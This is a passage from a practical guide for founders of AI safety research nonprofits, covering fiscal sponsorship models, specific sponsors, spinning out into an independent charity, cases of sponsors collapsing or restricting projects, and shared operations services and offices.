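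Our foundation would still pay its $200,000 to the sponsor, which would own the money and be accountable for it. After deducting its fee, the sponsor would grant the remaining $186,000 to the researchers' entity. The entity would then own that money, subject to the agreement, and would hire its own staff and sign its own contracts.

Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, according to Northeastern University School of Law. If the entity spends evenly and is reimbursed every three months, it needs $46,500 in cash before the first reimbursement, which a new team may not have.

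Fundraising is more awkward under Model C. Nonprofit Law Blog advises that the entity shouldn't normally ask for donations, and that the people behind it should raise money as authorized volunteers of the sponsor, for purposes the sponsor could support in another way if the entity broke its agreement. A website that invites visitors to "donate to our company" through a sponsor's payment page could make the sponsor look like a conduit. Model C grants also usually have to fund a defined project rather than the entity's general costs.

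*Nonprofit Law Blog* suggests reserving "fiscal sponsorship" for Model A, partly because the shared name could lead legislators to write one rule that harms both forms. Some providers also use the term for what lawyers call Model F, or technical assistance, which is bookkeeping and similar help for an organization that already has charity status. Petit points out that the assisted charity stays in control under Model F. A founder should ask which form a sponsor offers before comparing anything else.

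### Jobs, lawsuits, ideas and exits

Under Model A, the sponsor hires the researcher as a regular employee, often with health insurance and a pension plan that a team of two would struggle to arrange. The sponsor can also dismiss the founder, at least formally. Under Model C, the project's own legal entity has to be the employer, and the project is responsible for its own tax return, according to the law firm Venable (2021). A lone researcher who receives a Model C grant personally may owe tax on it and has to arrange their own insurance.

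Liability also depends on the model. Under Model A the sponsor is legally responsible for the project, so it has good reason to be cautious about travel, events and risky contracts. If the project has an advisory committee, Nonprofit Law Blog suggests making it an internal body of the sponsor so that the sponsor's insurance can cover its members. Under Model C the entity needs its own insurance policy. Founders who never incorporated have no company to protect their savings from a lawsuit.

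In the United States, an employer generally owns the copyright in what employees write for their jobs, so under Model A the sponsor owns the project's code and reports unless a contract provides otherwise. Ownership matters little for a paper that anyone can read, but a great deal for the project's name, its web domain and any private test questions, which lose their value if they leak. Under Model C, the sponsored entity usually keeps its rights. Breaking Through the Lens' *Fiscal Sponsorship*, which sets out a film sponsor's terms, states that the sponsor acquires no rights to the project.

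Model C is easier to leave than Model A, because the team's own entity already employs the staff and holds the contracts and copyrights. The team mainly needs another way to receive grants and an arrangement for any money the sponsor hasn't yet paid out. A Model A project has to move everything, including the founders' jobs.

Model A is usually the better choice for two researchers who want a salary and have never run a payroll. Model C makes more sense for a team that already has a working legal entity, perhaps in another country, and lacks only US charity status.

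### A team in London

Suppose the two researchers live in London. They can still use a US sponsor, and they have a few ways to do it.

The most convenient sponsor is one that can employ people in Britain. Rethink Priorities sponsors outside teams through its *Special Projects* program, which hires through a US or a UK entity. In other countries it uses an employer of record, a company that employs someone locally on another organization's behalf. The program reports 32 successful applications for US and UK work visas. Ashgro works with projects in most countries. In a testimonial in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, credits the sponsor with working out how to pay a global team.

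Some sponsors pay foreign team members as contractors. This is simpler, but local law may treat a person who works full-time for one project under its direction as an employee, and the sponsor could then owe back taxes.

The researchers could also set up a British entity and receive a Model C grant. The sponsor would have to approve the work and check that the entity spent the money on charitable purposes, as it would in California. IDA, a US sponsor of documentary films, uses Model C. Its *General Information FAQ* says that IDA accepts foreign applicants but that US tax withholding may apply. This can depend on where the team works, so it is worth asking an accountant before the first payment.

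A US sponsor won't help much with British donors, because they need to give to a UK charity to use Gift Aid, the tax relief that adds 25% to many donations. A London team funded by American foundations can ignore this, but a team that expects many small gifts from UK donors would do better with a UK host or its own registered charity.

Exchange rates can also reduce a project's funds. $186,000 is worth £148,800 at $1.25 to the pound, but about £137,800 at $1.35. The difference of about £11,000 could be several weeks of payroll.

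### Sponsors open to AI safety projects in 2026

Ashgro is the most specialized choice. It looks for AI safety projects that are temporary or too small to run their own charity, such as an independent researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group. Its users include Timaeus, the research group on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. Grantable puts Ashgro's 2024 revenue at $4.2 million, so it is experienced but still small.

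Rethink Priorities offers much more help, including full hiring rounds, but is much harder to get into. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, up from the 66 and 11 it reported in 2024. That is four more projects from another 129 expressions of interest, or about 3%. Many of those inquiries may have been casual or unsuitable, so the rate for serious applicants is probably higher, but acceptance is still too uncertain to be a founder's only plan.

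Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call. Convergence wants projects that will start within six months and spend at least $100,000 a year, which excludes most people on a first individual grant. It doesn't name its legal model, but it pays the hosted teams and reports their work as its own, which suggests Model A.

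SparkWell is a program of the charity Anti Entropy for projects that intend to become independent. Anti Entropy's *Accelerate your nonprofit’s path to impact* describes tracks of 6, 12 or 24 months, and each project gets a mentor who follows its progress toward becoming a separate entity. AI Safety Brazil joined SparkWell on the 24-month track. The program isn't limited to AI safety, and it doesn't take for-profit companies.

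Convergence asks for strong funding prospects, and Anti Entropy wants applicants to have confirmed money, a late-stage application or promising talks with a funder. But some funders want to know which charity will receive a grant before they award it. Founders can avoid this deadlock by approaching a sponsor while their first grant application is pending and asking for an agreement conditional on the grant. If they wait for the award letter, the sponsor's review will delay them further.

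The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mostly serves university groups, which already have a legal home but often can't hire or buy things quickly. In April 2026, for example, BERI was recruiting an assistant for a robotics safety lab at Princeton, to work ten hours a week as a BERI hire. It supported more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries and was expanding to meet demand. Despite this growth, an independent team may not be able to apply year-round, because BERI has taken new university groups through calls with a deadline.

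The *Founder Toolkit* describes Beacon's services as sponsorship, administrative support and "bureaucracy shielding" for researchers working on catastrophic risk, but doesn't give its eligibility rules or legal form. Founders would have to ask about both, and about who is on the board, because Beacon is too new to have a record to check.

Manifund calls part of its work fiscal sponsorship, but this may not be what a founder needs. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund offers to handle sponsorship and payments for regranters who put their own money into the pools they give away. That helps people who want to make grants, but it doesn't mean Manifund will run payroll for a team that wants an employer. In 2024, Manifund's legal entity, Manifold for Charity, itself paid Ashgro $58,900 for the research group Apart, according to Grantable.

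The last option, Players Philanthropy Fund, is a generalist that hosts projects in 35 countries. Its *Fiscal Sponsorship* page advertises a free application and setup in under two weeks. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* gives a minimum budget of $30,000 a year, which many first grants would cover. The directory lists bookkeeping, a project bank account and expense processing but not payroll, so a team with staff should ask about payroll before applying. Most young teams can't meet other generalists' requirements. For example, Proteus Fund's *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQ* (2025) sets a minimum of $500,000 and excludes projects outside the United States.

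| Sponsor | Best suited to | Legal form | Accepting projects in 2026? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Small or temporary AI safety projects | Generally Model A | Invited inquiries in January | Ashgro |
| Special Projects | Teams that need hiring, visas and events as well | Staff join a US or UK entity, as in Model A | Took expressions of interest in May | Rethink Priorities |
| BERI | University research groups | Not stated | Growing in April; ask about the next call | BERI |
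| Convergence Analysis | Funded research teams spending $100,000 or more a year | Apparently Model A | Open call, limited places | Convergence Analysis |
| SparkWell | Projects that plan to become independent | Projects operate inside Anti Entropy | Described as open in January | Anti Entropy |
| Beacon | Researchers working on catastrophic risk | Not stated | Listed in May; confirm directly | *Founder Toolkit* |
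| Manifund | Regranters | Not stated | Yes for regranters; unclear for teams with staff | Manifund |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Charitable projects of any kind | Model A or C | Listed as a sponsor in June | Fiscal Sponsor Directory |

A team of two with $200,000 for one year meets the published requirements of most of these sponsors. With $40,000, it would probably have to choose between Ashgro and Players Philanthropy Fund.

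### Moving into a new charity

As a Model A project grows, its founders may want their own board, bank account and hiring rules. To get them, the project has to spin out, and the founders should prepare for this before they join a sponsor. Northeastern University School of Law recommends discussing the transfer of assets early and agreeing on a timetable, since the sponsor controls everything the project would take with it.

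Say our researchers have won a second grant of $500,000 over two years and decide in January to leave.

The founders first create the new entity, which in most US states means filing articles of incorporation for a nonprofit corporation, appointing a board, adopting bylaws and getting a tax number from the IRS. A competent founder with a lawyer can do this in a few weeks, but finding independent board members who understand the work may take longer.

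The team then applies for tax-exempt status. Small organizations can use a short application, Form 1023-EZ, if they expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year and meet a few other conditions. Our team is too large for it and has to file the full Form 1023, with a description of its activities and several years of budgets. The IRS commonly takes about six months to decide, and can take longer if it has questions. If the team files within 27 months of incorporating, approval normally takes effect from the date of incorporation. But many funders won't pay until they see the IRS's approval letter, so the project stays with its sponsor until then.

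While they wait, the founders can open a bank account, buy insurance, choose a payroll provider and register as an employer. They should also ask funders about the grants. The sponsor is the legal grantee, so the founders don't own the unspent money and can't withdraw it, and the funder may have to approve its transfer to the new charity. The funder will probably also want a new agreement for later payments. If $300,000 of the second grant remains, with $200,000 of it already at the sponsor, the sponsor can grant that $200,000 to the new charity for the same purpose, and the funder can pay the charity the other $100,000 directly.

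The staff then leave the sponsor's payroll and join the new employer's, ideally the next day, with an agreement on unused vacation and no gap in health insurance. For employees on work visas, a new US employer usually has to file its own petition, and a British one needs its own license to sponsor skilled workers. A team that depends on a foreign researcher may have to schedule the whole move around the visa.

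Finally, the sponsor assigns the contracts, copyrights, domain names and data licenses. Some suppliers will want to sign a new contract, and a computing company may withdraw a research discount it gave the sponsor. The sponsor settles the last bills and sends final accounts. January 1 is a convenient transfer date for a US team, because each employee then has one employer per tax year.

Our team would therefore need about a year. SparkWell's tracks suggest a similar range, and Anti Entropy treats six months as the minimum for a project to establish operations and prepare for independence. A small team that already has its tax letter could finish the transfer in two or three months. Larger organizations may need a grant to cover the cost of leaving. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy paid some of the Centre for Effective Altruism's costs of separating from its US host in 2024.

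Founders may have to do all this while raising their next grant. Planning a spin-out for the last six months of a team's runway is risky, because funders may hesitate to sign an agreement with an entity that doesn't yet have tax status. Several projects have spun out successfully, including Epoch and Apollo Research, which both left Rethink Priorities' program.

### When to use a sponsor

Sponsorship is best for a project that may not last. The *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020) from NYLPI, a New York public interest law group, recommends it for short-term projects and for people testing whether they can raise enough money to justify applying for tax-exempt status. Many first grants in AI safety pay for this kind of trial. If the trial fails after ten months, the researchers can write up what they learned and stop without having to dissolve a charity.

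Fiscal sponsorship also suits a team that needs to start quickly. A sponsor that replies in two weeks can save months compared with a full application for tax-exempt status, and a team with $150,000 and ten months of runway can't spend six of them waiting for the IRS.

Founding a charity directly makes more sense for the smallest and largest groups. A US group that expects less than $50,000 a year and has no employees can often use the short form and do its own bookkeeping. A group with several years of funding and an experienced operations manager gets less from a sponsor's systems and may resent the sponsor's rules. It should first check how long it would depend on a single private donor, because a charity that does so for too long can lose its public charity status and become a private foundation, which has stricter rules and fewer willing funders.

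Some work is a poor fit for fiscal sponsorship. More Light, which supports whistleblowers inside AI companies, could involve its host in expensive lawsuits, so a cautious sponsor might refuse it or restrict its work. A startup that wants investors can't use Model A, because a Model A project has no shares to sell and so can't sign a SAFE. Founders who are unsure whether they are building a charity or a company should decide before they put valuable software inside a sponsor, since a charity generally can't give its assets to a private business for free.

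Founders who are fairly confident their organization will last can join a sponsor to receive their first grant, incorporate their own nonprofit in the same month, and file for tax status while the sponsor pays their salaries. This takes some legal work and a few weekends, and they may never need their own nonprofit. But if a large grant arrives, they will already have finished the slowest part of leaving the sponsor.

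## What happens to a project when its sponsor fails or restricts it?

Incorporating a nonprofit early also helps founders if their sponsor fails or restricts the project. A sponsor can run out of money, close its program, face a lawsuit or refuse to allow something the project wants to do. A project can lose its money or legal home for any of these reasons, even if its work is sound.

### Why a balance isn't cash

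Under Model A, the sponsor owns the project's money, and the project's balance is only a line in the sponsor's accounts. Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) describes a founder who has raised $80,000, can see it on a budget line under the project's name, and requests a check but doesn't receive it.

Suppose a sponsor keeps three projects' money in one bank account. Project A has $100,000 left to spend and project B has $60,000. Project C has spent $40,000 that a government grant will reimburse once C submits its receipts. The account therefore holds $120,000 against the $160,000 that belongs to A and B, a gap that closes when the government pays. But if the sponsor has also spent $50,000 from the account on its own rent and salaries, the balance is $70,000, and the account will still be $50,000 short after C's reimbursement arrives. Nobody notices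 the shortfall while A and B spend a little each month, but A discovers it when it asks to move its $100,000 to another charity.

Something like this happened at the San Francisco Parks Alliance, a charity that supported public parks and sponsored dozens of community groups. In ABC7 News' *SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing*, a member of one group says they asked to move its $103,000 to another nonprofit and were told the funds weren't available. KQED reported that the alliance's leaders admitted to spending at least $3.8 million of restricted money on operating costs.

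Donors give restricted money for a stated purpose, so a sponsor that spends it on its own rent breaks the terms of the gift. A Model A project isn't a legal entity, so it normally can't sue, and its founders may be able to claim unpaid wages but not the grant. The funder or the state attorney general usually has to act, and a small team may run out of savings before either does.

### Sponsors that ran out of money

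The Parks Alliance closed in 2025. KQED found that in 2017, within a month of becoming its programs director, Amanda Montez had noticed off-the-books loans to the groups it sponsored. A founder choosing a sponsor would have had little chance of seeing these warning signs.

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia failed much like the imaginary sponsor above. It didn't track how it distributed its projects' money, so projects with cash unknowingly paid for projects without it. Thaddeus Squire of Social Impact Commons, which helped the federation wind down, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the deficit built up over years because "money that was borrowed was not put back." The federation's chief executive blamed poor management and denied embezzlement.

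The federation closed its sponsorship program on December 31, 2025. Social Impact Commons counted 24 active projects that had lost $426,081 in total, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. A campaign by affected founders puts the figures at 62 organizations and $719,812. On the lower count, the average loss was under $18,000. But some staff had stopped receiving paychecks the summer before, which may have done as much damage as the missing money. Ones Up, a youth careers program of roughly $800,000, had to tell teenagers that it couldn't pay them, and it closed permanently. Another group, Decolonize Philly, found a new sponsor.

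Many of these groups can now hope only for donations. After a similar collapse in San Francisco, local donors raised millions of dollars for the affected groups. Squire told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the federation and the state attorney general's office supported doing the same in Philadelphia. The federation's chief executive couldn't say when any relief money would arrive.

Other projects got even less warning. The International Humanities Center, a California sponsor, became hard to reach in late 2011, and by early January some of its projects had learned that it was out of business, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. LAist reported that at least 200 California nonprofits may have lost money, reportedly including $400,000 for the work of the Afghan Women's Mission. The Los Angeles Times (2012) found that signs of trouble had appeared at least 18 months before the center shut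 down. One film festival director, who lost $50,000 and his salary, told the paper he was living in his car.

A sponsor with well-known backers can still collapse. The ZeroDivide Foundation in San Francisco brought in more than $50 million over its lifetime, some of it from the Ford, Hewlett and Packard foundations. When it shut down in 2016, about $600,000 that a journalism organization had raised was gone, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Foundation Collapsed. Its Money Is Gone* (2019).

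Reports that Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, another California sponsor, failed in 2025 are unconfirmed, and funders' records are evidence against them. The Ford Foundation approved $750,000 for one of its projects in June 2025, for work until April 2027, and MacArthur Foundation's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc* lists another grant in 2026. These grants don't prove that the sponsor can pay everyone, but foundations rarely send new money to a charity they know has closed. The sponsor did suffer a serious setback when a federal agreement with $52 million in obligations ended in May 2025 instead of January 2028, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs* puts the number of sponsored projects at 250, and their founders would do well to ask the sponsor for current accounts.

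None of the sponsors that lost projects' money specialized in AI safety, and WHYY describes such failures as infrequent. The risk is still worth planning for, because most teams on a first grant would not survive losing $100,000.

### Seven months to leave

Open Collective Foundation gave its projects more time. On February 28, 2024, it told more than 600 projects that it would dissolve at the end of the year (Strode, 2024). They could spend their money and close, move to another sponsor, or transfer everything to another charity.

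The practical deadlines were much closer. Open Collective, the fundraising platform that hosted the projects' pages, listed March 15 as the last day to accept donations and June 30 as the last day to have employees. A project that applied for tax-exempt status on the day of the announcement would have waited about six months, the usual time, and received its letter at the end of August. By then it would have had no employees for two months and no new donations for more than five. Any project with employees therefore needed another sponsor quickly, when hundreds of others might also be looking.

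The sponsorship program ended on September 30. *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reports that many projects formed their own charities or found new sponsors, while many others had to shut down. It doesn't give numbers for either group.

### Effective Ventures after FTX

Effective Ventures is the case closest to AI safety. It consisted of two charities, one in the US and one in the UK, that hosted some of the best-known organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* (Elizabeth, 2023) names ten of its projects, including BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

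The two charities had also taken money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and this exposed them to claims from its bankruptcy estate. The projects were not separate legal entities, so a claim against either charity threatened every project it hosted, including any that had received no money from FTX.

In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that it had settled with the estate and planned to turn its projects into independent organizations. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, became independent on August 31, 2024. The career advice group 80,000 Hours announced in its *Quick takes* on May 28, 2025 that it had also become independent and now had two new entities with their own boards.

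Both organizations survived, and in *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, 80,000 Hours thanks Effective Ventures' leaders for the "countless hours" they spent helping the projects continue their work. But the move took 80,000 Hours about 17 months, which a large organization with its own operations staff can manage, while a team of two with a year's funding would run out of money before it finished.

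### Lobbying limits and late payments

Most founders will never see their sponsor collapse, but they will have to follow its rules. For policy groups, the limit on lobbying may matter most. Lobbying here means asking legislators, directly or through the public, to support or oppose particular legislation. A report on AI risks that takes no position on a bill usually doesn't count as lobbying.

US law allows a public charity to lobby as long as lobbying isn't a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose a test based on spending instead. Under that test, a charity's yearly lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. At most a quarter of that limit can go toward appeals to the public.

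The lobbying limit applies to the sponsor as a whole. A sponsor with 20 projects that each spend $200,000 a year has a budget of $4 million and can spend $350,000 on lobbying, an average of $17,500 per project. Each project could spend $40,000 if it were an independent charity. If 19 of the projects do only technical research, the sponsor could in principle let the remaining policy group spend far more than $40,000. But the sponsor decides how much the group can spend, and it risks a tax penalty if it miscounts its lobbying expenses.

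Slow payment is a more ordinary complaint. A project lead approves an invoice, but the sponsor's finance staff may have 30 other projects to handle, and a contractor waits six weeks for $2,000. This is usually a nuisance, but late payments were also among the first signs of trouble in Philadelphia, so founders have reason to ask about any delay that gets longer each month.

### Does a shared legal entity make projects too cautious?

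Elizabeth, a blogger who had run a sponsored project, argued in November 2023 that the worst drawback of sponsorship is hard to see. Projects in one legal entity share legal risk almost equally, and the public tends to blame all of them for one project's scandal. The simplest response is for everyone to take fewer risks, so the group turns down things that would have been worthwhile for a project on its own. Even when nobody objects, a project has to check with the others, and people often give up because asking takes too long.

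In Elizabeth's main example, the leader of a project at Effective Ventures wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue, but someone at Effective Ventures said no. The leader later conceded that the comments had been motivated by anger and that more persistence might have won approval. Elizabeth couldn't publish the details without identifying the leader, who couldn't speak openly without consulting colleagues. The example is therefore weak evidence that anything valuable was lost, though it gives decent support to her claim that such losses are hard to measure.

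Elizabeth also cited Giving What We Can, whose director said the Effective Ventures board stopped the group's pledge drive after FTX collapsed. The board had made a conservative rule and didn't have time to consider exceptions. Elizabeth thought that decision was reasonable, but expected the same lack of time to cause problems in other cases.

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the research group QURI, replied that the benefits of size generally outweigh the drawbacks and that Effective Ventures was an unusually bad case, hastily set up and unprepared for a disaster. QURI had been independent but joined Rethink Priorities so that he wouldn't have to hire operations staff, and he had seen no such problems there. Elizabeth answered that Effective Ventures had also been a rubber stamp "until it wasn't". A relaxed relationship with a sponsor that has never faced a crisis is weak evidence of how it would behave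 in one.

An anonymous reader objected more convincingly that projects share much of this risk whatever their legal form. A scandal at one effective altruism group hurts the others even when they are separate charities, so somebody should restrain projects that put everyone at risk. The reader added that a board may have good reasons to block statements during an investigation. The argument is convincing for reputational risk, but not for debts and lawsuits. The FTX estate would have had a much harder time getting money from a project that was a separate charity and had never taken money from FTX.

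The legal form of a sponsorship can also limit how far one project's liabilities spread within a sponsor. Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who worked on Rethink Priorities' sponsorship program, pointed to Model L, in which the sponsor owns a separate company for the project and most liabilities stay with that company. This should help protect the sponsor's other projects if one is sued. It gives a project less protection from its sponsor's bankruptcy, because the sponsor owns the company.

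Elizabeth guessed that several large organizations shouldn't share a legal entity, but that sponsorship still makes sense for short projects and for getting organizations started. That seems right for AI safety too. Two researchers who test models for a year will say little that would worry a sponsor's lawyer. But a group that publicly accuses AI companies of breaking their promises should ask who approves its statements, and how quickly, before it signs with a sponsor.

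### What to ask for before signing

Founders can start with the sponsor's audited accounts for the last two or three years. On the balance sheet, they can compare the money the sponsor holds for restricted purposes with its cash and investments. In the earlier example, they would see $160,000 of obligations and only $70,000 in the bank. They should also ask whether the sponsor ever uses one project's money to cover another's expenses, even for a few weeks. An audit covers a past year, though, and a sponsor can get into trouble before the next one.

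The next protection is segregated funds. Paul Vandeventer, who directed the Los Angeles sponsor Community Partners, told LAist that a sponsor "should never touch a dime" of a project's money for the sponsor's own core expenses. Founders should ask whether "segregated" means a separate bank account or only a separate line in the books. A separate account makes borrowing easier to detect and may help show a bankruptcy court which money is restricted. But a dishonest or desperate sponsor can still empty the account, because the sponsor controls it.

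An exit clause should let the project leave for any reason and require the sponsor to give several months' notice before ending the agreement. Open Collective Foundation's projects lost their employees three months before the program ended, so the notice period should cover payroll as well as the project's legal status, although no clause can make an insolvent sponsor pay salaries.

The agreement should also commit the sponsor to transfer the project's remaining money, name, website, data and code to another charity. This commitment is useful only if a charity is ready to receive the assets, and it can't recover money the sponsor has already spent.

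Finally, a project can limit how much of its money the sponsor holds. The simplest way is to ask the funder to pay in installments. If a $200,000 grant arrives in four quarterly payments and the team spends it evenly, the sponsor never holds much more than $50,000 of it. The funder may refuse the extra paperwork, and if it agrees, the team depends on it to pay on time. Founders who have their own tax-exempt charity can ask some donors to give to it directly, but then they have to do its bookkeeping.

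A team can also lose its reserve wherever it keeps the money. Flipcause, an online platform that collected donations for small nonprofits, was supposed to pay them within five days. In November 2025, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Fundraising Platform Flipcause to Immediately Stop Its Operations* (2025) put the delayed donations at about $500,000. Flipcause filed for bankruptcy the next month, owing nonprofits $29 million, according to *Bankruptcy hits nonprofits in San Luis Obispo, Santa Barbara counties* (Velie, 2026). The Philadelphia federation reportedly lost more than $84,000. The small charity 17 Strong got most of its money out because its treasurer had noticed late payments two years earlier and its board began to limit what went through the platform, but Flipcause still owed it $12,000.

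## What can shared operations staff and offices take over?

A team that leaves its sponsor controls its own bank account and has to keep its own books. An operations agency sells help with bookkeeping and much of the other work a sponsor would have done. It doesn't hold the client's money, employ the client's staff or lend anyone its charity status. The client keeps its own legal entity, buys only the work it wants and stays responsible for the result, so the tax office still fines the client if the agency misses a tax deadline.

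Founders can easily confuse SparkWell, Anti Entropy's sponsorship program, with the operations agency Impact Ops, partly because some of the same people work on both. In the comments on the program's launch post, *Announcing SparkWell*, a reader asked why the teams overlapped so much. According to the reply, a project that is still testing its idea should go to SparkWell for temporary sponsorship, while one that has decided to launch an entity, or already has one, should go to Impact Ops.

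### Six services from Impact Ops

Three co-founders started Impact Ops in April 2023. Two years later, they had a team of 11 and published what they had learned. The agency sells six services to nonprofits: finance, recruitment, entity setup, due diligence on donors and grantees, audits of a client's operations, and new systems such as databases. Clients ask most often for the first three. By mid-2025, it had supported more than 80 hiring rounds, the finances of more than 25 organizations, and more than 15 projects that needed an entity or the systems to run one, but it had done only four in-depth audits.

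One of the entity clients was Giving What We Can, which was leaving Effective Ventures. Impact Ops set up accounts for the organization's new UK and US entities, obtained a visa sponsorship license for the UK entity, arranged an employer of record for staff in other countries, and built the systems for receiving donations and making grants. A small team leaving a sponsor would have fewer of these tasks to do.

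Impact Ops first planned to sell HR support and to administer Salesforce, a customer database, for clients, but changed its plans in 2024 because clients wanted other services. It hired generalists first, to win clients and develop the services, and specialists later to deliver them. Staff from outside the nonprofit world helped it find job candidates beyond its usual circles. It could also reuse what it had worked out for one client with the next, which is the main economic argument for sharing operations staff.

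Impact Ops's client list doesn't seem to have grown since 2025. It counted more than 50 active clients that year, but about 40 in June 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, and some turnover is natural, because a client that hires the agency to set up an entity may need nothing more afterward. Still, the agency admits that it hasn't paid much attention to its counterfactual impact, the difference between what its clients achieved and what they would have achieved without it. It relies instead on whether satisfied clients come back and recommend it, and by that test a shorter list is mildly bad news.

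Most of these clients are also well past their first grant. They typically have about ten staff, a budget of around $1 million and a major funder such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Impact Ops says its clients' budgets usually start at $300,000, twice what a team on a $150,000 seed grant has. It also turns down organizations whose plans it finds unconvincing. Two researchers with ten months of funding probably need only a local bookkeeper for a few hours a month.

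### Part-time managers and engineers on call

In late 2025, Anti Entropy was advertising operations consulting for established organizations and its online library of operations guides, alongside SparkWell.

WorkStream Nonprofit, which was active in January 2026, offers a "fractional" chief operating officer, an experienced manager who works for an organization part-time. It also lends out executive assistants, trains clients' own staff, and runs a free program that assesses how ready an organization is to grow. Someone who helps run that program, and admits to being biased, complained that venture investors often help their companies with accounting and hiring, or introduce them to people who can help, while grantmakers don't seem to. The complaint seems fair, since grantmakers expect reports and call hiring a bottleneck.

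Shared staff can also include engineers. Building a test of an AI system can take dozens of engineers two to five months, and the AI safety group that designed it then has no work for them until its next project. EquiStamp's *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*, a 2025 funding application on Manifund, describes a pool of trained people who move between clients. EquiStamp has built tests for METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and for the UK AI Security Institute.

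EquiStamp was profitable but still had to turn away work. It paid its staff every week, while most clients paid after 30 days and the European Commission every six months. With $192,000 in the bank, it could cover about $192,000 in monthly salaries for clients who paid within a month, but only $32,000 a month for a client who took six. Manifund agreed to invest through a SAFE to close this gap. EquiStamp appears to have kept going and broadened its work, as an unofficial April 2026 copy of its *Research Operations for AI Safety* adds grant administration and hiring logistics to the list.

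### A five-person organization's year

A hypothetical US research charity has five staff and receives $800,000 a year from two foundations. It tests AI models, some before their public release, and wants to hire a sixth person.

| Task | When | What it can buy | What needs someone inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Monthly, with an annual tax return due in May | Bookkeeping, budget reports, a draft return | Explaining odd expenses, deciding which grant pays for what, signing the return |
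| Payroll | Monthly | Tax calculations, payments, filings | Approving raises and new starters |
| Contracts | March, when the cloud computing deal expires | Templates, legal review | Deciding which terms to accept |
| Hiring | April to June | Advertising, first screening, scheduling | Defining the job, designing the technical test, making the choice |
| Insurance | July | Quotes and paperwork from a broker | Disclosing risks, choosing the amount of cover |
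| Grant reports | September and December | Spending figures, reminders | Results, and what went wrong |
| Data security | All year | Device setup, access systems, an outside audit | Deciding who sees what, responding to a leak |

Payroll is the easiest of these to hand over. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, chief operating officers almost always leave payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants, even in small teams.

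Contracts look just as routine unless they contain an unusual term. Suppose an AI company offers a charity early access to a model in exchange for the right to read the charity's results before publication and ask for changes. A lawyer can explain the clause, but the director has to decide whether the charity can accept it and still call itself independent.

An agency can save a lot of time on hiring. Impact Ops ran searches for three roles at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva nonprofit, which left little work for the institute's own operations staff. But a recruiter has to understand the research to notice that an impressive candidate is a poor fit, and 80,000 Hours thinks this takes close work with the team. If our charity gives the agency only a vague description of a "research engineer", the agency will shortlist the wrong people.

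Handing grant reports to shared operations staff is a poor way to save time. A bookkeeper can show that a charity spent $38,000 on computing, but only the researchers know why half of it went to an experiment that failed. The funder may read that explanation shortly before deciding whether to renew the grant.

Data security is the hardest service to buy, and it isn't among Impact Ops' six services. Larger groups sometimes pay for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how an organization protects the data it handles. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers its platform for running AI tests, including access controls, software changes and risk mitigation. The report includes a formal assertion by METR's management, so the people running the platform remain responsible for it. Our charity of five probably can't justify such an audit, but it can name one person to remove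 departing employees' access the day they leave.

### When to hire instead

If an outside agency did 600 hours of this work a year, about a third of a full-time job, at $100 an hour, the charity would pay $60,000. An operations manager on a salary of $80,000 would cost about $96,000 with payroll taxes and benefits, so the agency is cheaper until the work reaches 960 hours a year, or around 18 hours a week. I made up these prices, so founders would need real quotes to make their own comparison.

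The switch should come a little before that point, because an employee can also take over some of the work in the last column, such as chasing researchers for their report, approving routine expenses and noticing that two people have bought the same software. A director who spends a day a week answering the agency's questions is already doing part of an operations manager's job, at the highest salary in the charity.

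Two of Impact Ops' clients were hiring their own operations staff in June 2026. ERA, which trains AI safety researchers in Cambridge, wanted a director of operations for £80,000–100,000 as it grew to 15–20 people or more. The Simon Institute wanted an operations and systems specialist for at least CHF 104,000. Impact Ops ran both searches, so an organization can hire its own operations staff and still buy some services. The agency's typical client has about ten staff, so organizations seem to commonly make a senior operations hire when they have between ten and twenty people. A team that runs events or brings in many people on visas will need one sooner.

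### Offices, lunches and neighbors

A shared office takes over the lease, the furniture and often lunch. It also puts a new team next to people it may want to hire or work with, which an agency can't do.

In its 2024 funding proposal, LISA had members chosen by its two directors and an advisory board of leaders from organizations already in the office. Applicants need a suitable mission, research ability and a good cultural fit. This is a sensible way to keep an office focused, but it gives established groups a say over newcomers who may compete with them for staff and grants. LISA can also withdraw any membership at its complete discretion, according to its *Membership overview*, so a team about to give up its own lease should ask how much notice it would get.

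By early 2025, LISA housed Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, several training programs and Catalyze Impact's incubator, along with researchers from more than 50 other organizations and universities. It had also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, immigration help and research fellowships if it could raise the money, so founders should ask which of these it now offers. LISA was still holding talks in 2026, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* records a new trustee that March.

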